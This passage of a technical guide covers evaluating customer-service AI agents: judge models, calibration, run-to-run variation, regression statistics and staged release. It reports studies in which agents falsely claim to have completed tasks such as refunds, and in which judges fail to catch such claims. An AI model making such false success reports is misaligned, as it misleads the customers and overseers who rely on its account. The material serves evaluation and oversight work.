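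Five judge models read the runs under five different prompts. The highest score was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message present, it scored 0.58. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise the best score. The judges also rated honest failures, such as an agent admitting it couldn't issue a refund, as more suspicious than false successes, such as an agent falsely saying it had issued one.

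Simple text classifiers, trained on labelled runs to recognise words and word pairs that accompany false success, scored about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. The AppWorld test contained no real successes, so the graders had to separate false successes from honest failures instead. The best classifier scored 0.95 using only the list of calls. The best judge scored 0.54, although it also had the task instruction and a reminder that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires changes.

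Advani then supposed that a company has people read only the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier's selection contained 72% of the false successes, and the best judge's contained 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge's selection could contain only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the better comparison.

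The 72% is probably optimistic too, because it is too high for an AUROC of 0.83 and fits the scores above 0.9 that the classifier reached when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. Even at that level, half of the flagged runs were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66–0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest classifier to 0.83.

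The classifier learns how particular agents word their messages, without checking the records, and that wording may change with the next model. The shop can check a refund directly by querying the ledger. A classifier is more useful for claims that no record can settle, such as "I've explained this to the courier."

### Newer judges

The judges in Advani's study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Later tests suggest that a confident account misleads the best judges less, but that these judges make other mistakes.

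In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) asked judges whether a generated video showed an event, such as a woman drinking from a mug. Some judges also received a log that recorded the video tool's run as successful. With the log, three open-weight judges accepted 78–90% of the videos in which the event was missing, up from 7–19% without it. When told to use only the images, they still accepted 41–63%. The log hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5, though Xu tested the last two on few videos.

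Xu's remedy is to show the judge only the evidence that can settle each question. For the shop, a judge deciding whether the customer received her money would see the ledger but not the agent's messages, which would go to a judge deciding whether the agent was polite.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested four judges on customer service and coding runs. In a randomised test, showing the judges the agent's final message had no measurable effect on how often they accepted failed work. But on the customer service runs, every judge's errors varied by agent, even when the task and outcome were the same. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a habit that doesn't affect the benchmark score. On coding tasks, the judges accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable agents.

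The direction of the errors also varies. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that judges approved too many runs, and some recognised only half of the failed ones. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language-model judges of web agents were often too strict. When they called a run successful, they were right 77–89% of the time, but they recognised only 35–65% of the successful runs. They were also poor at detecting unwanted side effects, with F1 scores of 27–34 out of 100, although the test contained only 19 such cases. The kettle case's check on all other records would catch many side effects.

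### Why high precision can hide missed cases

These results seem to conflict with the study of corrupt success by Cao and colleagues, in which people confirmed 94–95% of the runs a judge had flagged. That judge, GPT-5, had the policy and the correct answer for each task, and it answered separate questions about actions and statements. This setup probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Advani's judges did poorly even with the task specification.

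The studies also measured different things. The 94–95% is precision, the share of flags that are right. Cao and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity, the share of wrong runs that a judge flags, because they read only flagged runs. A judge that flags ten of 100 wrong runs and no correct ones has 100% precision but only 10% sensitivity.

Precision also depends on how common mistakes are. The judge flagged 78% of Mistral-Large-3's airline successes, and people confirmed 95% of those flags. A grader that flagged all of that model's successes would have been right at least 74% of the time. The same judge would have lower precision at a company where few runs contain mistakes.

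*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a live agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations, but the automatic grader that decides whether a conversation passes flagged none of them.

The judge model detected many of the problems, and its notes described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmation under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use these scores. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A better judge model would have changed nothing until somebody added the missing categories and connected the scores to the check.

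### Calibrating a judge and correcting its count

To calibrate a judge, the shop has it grade runs that people have already labelled right or wrong, without showing it the labels. Suppose people labelled 100 runs wrong and 200 right, and the judge flags 70 of the wrong runs and 10 of the right ones. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong runs that it flags, is 70/100 = 0.70. Its specificity, the share of right runs that it passes, is 190/200 = 0.95. All the shop's figures here are illustrative.

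The judge then reads a month's 10,000 requests and flags 8% of them. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some mistakes, so 8% isn't the true rate of wrong runs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways that a flag can arise:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

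true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the shop, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.65, or 4.6%.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs | 323 | 139 | 462 |
| Correct runs | 477 | 9,061 | 9,538 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Only about 40% of the judge's flags are right (323 of 800), although it passes 95% of correct runs. There are so many correct runs that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than the runs with mistakes do.

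Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, with a confidence interval that also allows for errors in the calibration. The interval matters because, with 10 false alarms in 200 correct runs, the judge's real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. At 3%, the formula estimates that 7.5% of runs are wrong, and at 8% it estimates that none are. With 100 false alarms in 2,000 correct runs, the estimated share of wrong runs would narrow to about 3–6%, if the sensitivity really is 0.70.

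*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, meaning the judge barely distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the ordering agent, because no formula can recover the number of defects from zero flags.

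Finding enough wrong runs is the hard part. If 4.6% of live runs are wrong, staff would have to read about 2,200 to find 100. The shop can add failed test runs and plant faults in correct ones, but planted faults may be easier to detect. In Mohammadi's study, a judge flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 that occurred when a model ran the desk.

The shop also has to repeat the calibration when it changes the agent, even if the judge stays the same. Li used calibration data from an old version of a coding agent to correct the judges' scores for the new version. The average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Updating the software that runs the judge can also change its verdicts. After one such update, Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 23 of the same 100 correct runs instead of 33, although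 the model and the prompt had not changed.

### Disagreement and self-preference

Two judges can disagree about the same run, especially when the question is vague. Kaynar and colleagues asked two Claude models to sort 216 runs into types of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or repeating a failed call, and the models agreed on 67% of them. Agreement rose to 94% when the same models compared the final answers with known ones.

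Explicit criteria help even when a task has no single known answer. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on phone tasks with personal preferences, a judge with a list of criteria matched human verdicts on 97 of 100 runs. A different judge agreed with the first on 96.4% of verdicts. The shop's judge should therefore answer "Did the agent promise anything that the policy doesn't offer?" rather than "Was this handled well?" Agreement alone doesn't show that a verdict is right, though, since two judges can make the same mistake.

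Judges also tend to favour work by related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges rated how agents handled complaints. After adjusting for how generously each judge used the scale, the study found that each favoured its own model family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and much smaller for GPT-5. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded against a list of detailed criteria, and it was stronger when a judge recognised the output as its own.

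If the shop compares two models for its agent, it should use a judge from a different family than either model. That judge may still be biased, because the complaint-handling judges also favoured or marked down families other than their own. The shop can check for bias by calibrating the judge separately on labelled runs from each candidate.

### The limits of human review

Calibration treats the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of phone agents and judged whether each had succeeded. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of verdicts on average, and they settled the rest by discussion. If the shop's reviewers miss a wrong refund that the judge flags, the calibration will count the flag as a false alarm.

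Confident wording can influence people as well as models. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which human raters judged assertive answers to be more factual, though they were not, and evidence that training on human feedback can improve a model's persuasiveness more than its accuracy. A reviewer who reads "Your refund has been processed" may not open the ledger, so the review screen should show the ledger entry beside the conversation.

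Reviewers may also rely too much on the judge's verdict. Advani's annotators saw the automatic label only after entering their own, and the shop can do the same. It should also mix some unflagged runs into the queue without marking them. Otherwise reviewers know that the judge flagged every run they see, and nobody finds the mistakes it missed.

Fatigue is harder to quantify because these studies mostly measure whether reviewers agree, not how their accuracy changes over a long shift. The workload is still a concern, since reviewing the 800 flags in the example at five minutes each would take 67 hours a month, and about 60% of them would be false alarms. A reviewer who has just dismissed flags on six correct refunds may look less carefully at the seventh refund.

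The shop can measure this by mixing 20 refunds it knows are wrong into each review session. If reviewers find 18 of the 20 on Monday morning but only 12 on Friday afternoon, shorter sessions would probably improve the labels more than a longer list of criteria.

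## Comparing versions when results vary from run to run

Suppose the shop rewrites its agent's instructions and reruns the 40 cases in its regression suite. The old version passed 38, and the new one passes 36. Two more failures would prove that a change to `decide_refund` had broken something, but with the agent they may be due to chance. If the old version has a 95% chance of passing each case, it will pass 36 or fewer in about 14% of runs of the suite.

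### Why the same request gives different results

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token it knows a score, z, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how even the probabilities are. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through the formula for a support agent with four possible next actions, treating each action as a single token for simplicity.

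| Next action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw can lead the agent to escalate a case instead of issuing a refund.

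The same request often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

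The cause is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. This changes the token scores only slightly, but it can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks. Whether the shop's agent escalates a case can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

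Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a free program for running models. A company that rents its model usually can't choose the server software. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many regression suites still rely on temperature zero to make results repeatable.

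An agent's results also vary for reasons outside the model's calculations.

| Cause | Example | What the shop can hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The agent escalates instead of asking a question | The seed that starts the random numbers, if the supplier offers one |
| Server load | Two nearly tied tokens change places | The order of additions, on its own servers |
| Context | The agent retrieves a different page of the policy | A saved copy of everything the model received |
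| Tools | The order search times out | Recorded results or a test database |
| Supplier update | A new model replaces the old one under the same name | A dated model version, if the supplier offers one |

Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds and recorded tool results for diagnosing problems, because they let a tester change one thing at a time. But an agent that behaves the same way on every run can still be wrong. To compare versions overall, the shop should use the same settings it uses with customers. Pan and colleagues add that earlier evidence may no longer hold after any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow, so the team should retest the affected parts.

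### One success or success every time

One run per case can't separate a case that the agent always handles from one that it handles by luck. With several runs per case, testers can calculate two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If one run of a case succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

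pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

For a whole suite, the tester calculates the measure for each case and then averages the results. Averaging the success rates first gives a different answer unless every case has the same chance of success. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the cases and succeeds 50% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 75%, and its pass^3 is (1 + 0.5³)/2, or 56%. Cubing the average would give 42%.

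| k | pass@k | pass^k | Average success rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% | 56% |
| 3 | 94% | 56% | 42% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 50.2% | 10% |

As k grows, pass^k approaches 50%, the share of cases that the agent always handles, and pass@k approaches 100%. A high pass@k would be useful to a programmer who can run tests on eight attempts and keep the one that works. The refund agent gets only one attempt at each customer's refund, so pass@k would overstate its reliability.

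A pass^3 of 56% means that if three customers brought each problem to the agent, it would treat all three correctly for 56% of the problems. On average, each customer has a 25% chance of a wrong decision, not 44%.

With few runs, the tester should estimate pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, by counting groups of three runs instead of cubing the observed success rate. If four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%. Cubing 80% would give 51%, and on average cubing overestimates pass^3.

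### Three possible verdicts

An agent has regressed if its success rate falls by more than an agreed margin, which the team should choose before it sees any results. Sometimes there are too few runs to tell whether the rate fell that far, so Bhardwaj's testing tool, AgentAssay, returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

AgentAssay checks a version against a required success rate by calculating a 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the observed results reasonably well. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, so it passes only if the lower end of the interval is at least 85%.

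| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1–93.4% | Pass |

Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions is less satisfactory. It returns "fail" only if the observed drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as the margin. When the true drop equals the margin, the rule will miss it in about half of comparisons, no matter how many runs are used, because chance makes the observed drop smaller than the true one about half the time. This contradicts Bhardwaj's claim that enough runs will give the rule any desired chance of catching such a drop.

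It is simpler to calculate a confidence interval for the drop and compare it with the margin. Here the margin is 2 percentage points, and the figures are illustrative.

| Estimated drop | 90% interval for the drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −1.5 to 1.5 | Pass |
| 5 points | 1.5 to 8.5 | Not enough evidence |
| 8 points | 4.5 to 11.5 | Fail |

When the interval is 1.5 to 8.5 points, the new version is almost certainly worse, but perhaps by less than the margin. The shop can pay for more runs or keep the old version. It shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as a pass, because a comparison with ten runs per version will rarely detect even a large difference.

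### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the drop that the shop wants to detect. If p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one, each version needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and z₂ sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real drop. For a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. A fall from 93% to 88% then requires

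2.487² × (0.0651 + 0.1056) / 0.05² ≈ 420 runs per version.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 71% | about 35 |
| 93% | 83% | about 130 |
| 93% | 88% | about 420 |
| 93% | 91% | about 2,270 |
| 93% | 92% | about 8,600 |

A team can detect a sudden, large drop in performance with few runs. In Bhardwaj's story of an agent that fell from 93% to 71% after a supplier's update, 35 runs would probably have revealed the drop. A slow decline of one point per release is nearly undetectable if the team compares each version only with the one before, so it should also keep an older version for comparison.

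Rare mistakes also take many runs to measure. If payments to strangers doubled from 0.5% to 1% of cases, the shop would need about 3,700 runs per version to detect the change with the same power. It makes more sense to block those payments in the harness than to rely on testing to detect an increase.

### Why repeated runs are not independent cases

Running 50 cases eight times each gives 400 results, but less information than running 400 different cases once. If the agent fails a request about a leaking kettle once, it will probably fail it again, and the later failures are little evidence of how it handles other customers' requests.

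For m cases with k runs each, the equivalent number of independent runs is

mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if one run's result is no guide to the next run of that case, and 1 if all runs of a case end the same way. For the agent that always succeeds on half the cases and succeeds half the time on the rest, ρ is 1/3.

| Runs of each of the 50 cases | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
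|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 |
| 8 | 400 | 120 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 147 |

However many times the shop repeats these 50 cases, it will never get more information than it would from running 150 different cases once each. If it can do 400 runs, it should usually write more cases before adding more repetitions.

The formula applies when the shop wants to estimate how the agent will handle customers in general. If the shop only wants to know whether the new version is worse on these 50 cases, more repetitions keep making the answer more precise, but it may not hold for requests unlike any of the 50.

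### Comparing the versions case by case

The shop can save many runs by giving both versions the same cases. Otherwise one version may do better only because it happened to get easier requests. A paired comparison with one run per case takes four steps:

1. Choose the cases and the acceptable risk of a false alarm.
2. Run both versions on every case from identical records. Alternate between them, so that a busy server or a supplier update affects both.
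3. Set aside the cases that both versions pass or both fail.
4. Count how many of the remaining cases each version wins.

Suppose the shop does this with 200 cases.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 174 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 2 | 12 |

The old version passes 186 cases (93%) and the new one passes 176 (88%). In 14 cases only one version passes, and in 12 of those it is the old one. If the versions were equally good, each of the 14 cases would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of the old version passing 12 or more of them would be 106/16,384, or 0.6%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. An ordinary comparison of 93% with 88%, which ignores the fact that both versions ran the same cases, gives a probability of about 4%.

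With disagreements in these proportions, a paired test would need about 170 cases for 80% power, while an unpaired test would need about 420 runs per version. Pairing loses this advantage if the two versions tend to fail on unrelated cases. Staff should also read the 12 traces in which only the new version failed, because those failures may share a cause, such as a sentence deleted from the instructions.

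When testers run each case several times, they subtract the new version's success rate from the old version's for each case and average the differences. Suppose they run 50 cases eight times on each version, the average drop is 5 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is 15/√50, or 2.1 points, where 50 is the number of cases, not the 400 runs per version. The 90% interval is then 5 ± 1.645 × 2.1, or 1.5 to 8.5 points, which is the inconclusive result in the earlier example.

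Testing each case separately for a decline makes at least one false alarm more likely as the number of cases grows. With 50 independent cases and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. AgentAssay corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/50, the next smallest with 5%/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

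### Stopping early

If the new version fails nearly every case at the start, there is no reason to run hundreds more. But a tester who repeatedly checks an ordinary significance test and stops as soon as the result looks significant will raise too many false alarms, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance.

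Suppose a 90% success rate is acceptable and 80% is not. The shop accepts a 5% risk of rejecting an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% risk of passing one that succeeds 80% of the time. The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After each success, add ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.118. After each failure, add ln(0.20/0.10), which is 0.693.
3. Pass the agent if the total falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25. Fail it if the total reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Otherwise, run another case.

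Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. One failure cancels nearly six successes. By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks needs about 100. Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 runs for an agent at 80%, but the formula in the same report gives 54.

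The cases must come in random order. If the suite begins with 20 simple refunds, the agent could pass before it has to handle a customer with two kettles. The shop should also set a maximum number of runs and report "not enough evidence" if the total is still between the limits after the last one.

### What AgentAssay's savings mean

Bhardwaj's March 2026 technical report on AgentAssay covers 7,605 runs with five models in online shopping, customer support and programming, at a total cost of $227. One experiment compared several ways of checking for a regression.

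| Method | New runs per check | Claimed saving | Claimed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | none | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded traces | 0 | 100% | 94% |

A fingerprint summarises a trace as a short list of numbers describing, for example, how much the agent wrote and which tools it used. AgentAssay tests whether the fingerprints of two sets of runs differ by more than chance would explain.

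The pass-or-fail tests scored 0% because every agent in this experiment passed every run, so there was no fall in the success rate to detect. The fingerprints scored 86% by detecting changes in behaviour, but Bhardwaj did not establish that any of these changes did harm. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still "in preparation".

The size of a change in the refund agent's fingerprint doesn't show how harmful the change is. If a new version writes shorter messages and looks up each order twice, its fingerprint changes even though every refund is still right. If it refunds the stranger's kettle instead of Ruth's, its fingerprint may barely change, because it uses the same tools in the same order and writes much the same message. A changed fingerprint is therefore a good reason to read some traces, but not a good reason to reject a version.

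The sequential test always stopped after exactly 22 runs because no run failed. It would need more runs, and so save less, with an agent that sometimes fails. The 100% saving comes from reusing recorded traces, which show only how the old version behaved, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version still needs live runs. The detection rates are also inconsistent within Bhardwaj's report, where the 86% appears elsewhere as 79% and the 94% as 98%. The formulas assume that runs are independent, but Bhardwaj notes that stored answers or a model update during the test would violate this.

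### The Princeton reliability study

A success rate, even a precise one, leaves out much of what a company needs to know about an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, adds four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides them into twelve measures. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

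| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same case end the same way each time? | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Success rate after the change / success rate before it, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often, and how badly, does it break rules? | 1 − share of runs with violations × their average severity |

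In the consistency formula, p is the share of a case's runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. Two agents that both succeed 75% of the time on average can therefore have different scores. With many runs, an agent that always succeeds on half the cases and succeeds half the time on the rest would score 0.5, while an agent with a 75% chance of success on every case would score 0.25.

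With only five runs, the formula scores erratic agents too highly. A case that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

This measure of outcomes makes up a third of the consistency score. Another third depends on whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and the rest on whether its cost and running time stay steady. A refund agent that sometimes asks about the leak before looking up the order would lose points for a harmless difference. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users leave out the part about actions.

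In the predictability formula, c is the agent's confidence that it succeeded, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model did each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, kept their suppliers' settings. The researchers then changed the conditions:

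- GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. "According to the most recent census data available" might become "latest census pls".
- The test software made tool calls fail at random, with a 20% chance of a fault in each call.
- The tools returned the same data in another format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
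- GPT-4o read the traces and recorded which rules the agent had broken and how serious each violation was.

### Reliability improved less than accuracy

Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Consistency of outcomes remained low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

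Rewording remained a problem for many models, while faults and changed formats did little damage. The result for faults offers limited reassurance, because few of them may have reached the agents. In the published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, would then reach the agent. Also, 90% of the faults were explicit errors such as timeouts, and only 5% were partial data, which led to many fabrications in the study by Kaynar and colleagues.

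Newer models, especially Claude models, estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but many still couldn't tell which of their own answers were wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to tell them apart. An agent without that ability can't apply the shop's escalation threshold by itself, even if its average confidence is right.

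The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that does catastrophic damage in 1% of runs and behaves safely in the rest would still have an excellent average. Reporting safety separately helps, but the safety score is also an average. The researchers weight a minor violation at 0.25 and a severe one at 1, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs. The shop should therefore look at the number of severe violations as well as the score.

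On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Recent models broke fewer rules overall, and severe violations were rare. These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which the study lists as a limitation.

They also point out that two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, that a different harness could change the results, and that agents may look more reliable at temperature zero than they would in normal use. The τ-bench results rest on only 26 cases, too few to separate models with similar scores, however often each case is run. Faults and changed formats together make up two-ninths of the overall score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, so that part of the score had little room to improve. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from the way the score is built.

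### Whether capability makes reliability measures unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately even if sufficiently capable models would also be reliable, because current agents are far from perfect accuracy and developers will keep moving to harder tasks as models improve. They accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for an agent that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence without ever being wrong.

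They also argue that two agents with the same accuracy can need very different handling. Suppose two refund agents each get 90% of requests right. One always fails when a relative writes on the customer's behalf, so the shop can send those requests to staff and let the agent decide the rest. The other fails on a different tenth of requests each time, so no simple rule will catch its mistakes.

The reply is persuasive as a case for measuring consistency, since the average success rate can't distinguish these two agents. It is weaker as a case for the single overall score, which can fall because an agent varies the order of its steps and rise because it fails the same cases every time. For a decision about refunds, the shop would learn more from the separate measures, especially how often the agent pays the wrong amount and whether rewording a request changes the result.

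## Releasing an agent and checking it in use

The shop can compare the success rates of two versions, but it needs to consider other conditions before releasing the new one to customers. It can set these out in a release rule, which the team should write before seeing any results so that nobody adjusts a limit to suit a version they like.

### A release rule for the refund agent

The shop's rule might have five conditions, with illustrative limits.

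| Condition | Limit | If the new version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests of the harness | All pass | Fix the code |
| Forbidden actions in the critical cases | None in 300 runs | Find the cause and, if possible, block the action in the harness |
| Success rate | The 90% interval for the drop stays below 2 points | Run more cases or keep the old version |
| Escalations | At most 12% of requests | Read the extra escalations |
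| Cost of running the model | At most $0.40 per request | Look for repeated calls |

The critical cases are 20 requests where a mistake would mean paying the wrong person, revealing another customer's details or skipping the identity check. The team runs each one 15 times. The team limits escalations because an agent could otherwise avoid every forbidden action by sending all requests to staff. Each extra percentage point of escalations costs the shop $800 a month.

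A version has to meet all five conditions, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the new version raises the success rate from 93% to 95%, or 200 more correct decisions a month, but shows five customers somebody else's address. The extra correct decisions don't help the people whose addresses the agent revealed, and the shop can't undo the disclosure. Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in their safety measures as a hard constraint for this reason. They also suggest that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same study, recommends stricter standards where nobody reviews the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still help a person who checks its work, but it shouldn't issue refunds alone.

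A version that sometimes breaks a rule can still pass a limit of zero violations. If it breaks the rule once in 1,000 runs, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation (0.999³⁰⁰). The limit also gives the team a reason to test less, since every extra run is another chance to fail. The shop should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and not keep rerunning a failed version until it passes. Showing that a violation occurs less than once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 runs without one, which is another reason to use the harness to block the worst mistakes.

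### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the agent receives copies of real requests and decides what to do, but the harness records its refunds and messages without carrying them out. Staff or the old version still deal with the customer. In the kettle case, the agent would propose a refund to the stranger's card while staff refunded the right order, and the difference would expose the mistake without any money going to the stranger. If the agent differs from staff or the old version on 140 of a week's 2,330 requests, staff have 140 pairs of decisions to read, and the agent will have been right in some of them.

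However, a shadow agent can't hold a conversation. If it asks which of two kettles leaks, nobody answers, so the comparison is most useful for requests the agent can handle without asking questions. The harness also has to return a fake "accepted" for each refund it blocks, and the agent may then check the ledger and find no record of the refund.

The next step is to let the agent propose a decision and have a person approve it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes similar arrangements, drawing on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or in pilots. One agent writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system, and another recommends repairs that engineers carry out. Some teams start with their own employees as users, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby.

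The shop can then let the agent act alone for a small share of customers, perhaps 5%. This reveals things that shadow running can't, such as whether customers understand the agent's questions and how many write again a week later. The shop should choose the customers at random and keep each on one version. But 5% of customers send only 500 requests a month. If the new version pays strangers in 0.5% of cases, there is an 8% chance that it won't do so at all in that month, and the shop could miss the error if it happened only two or three times.

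A daily spending limit caps the loss from a sudden fault. An agent that normally refunds about $700 a day to this group would hit a $1,500 limit and stop within a day if it started paying every request three times. The limit would have no effect on an agent that sends the usual number of $60 refunds to the wrong people.

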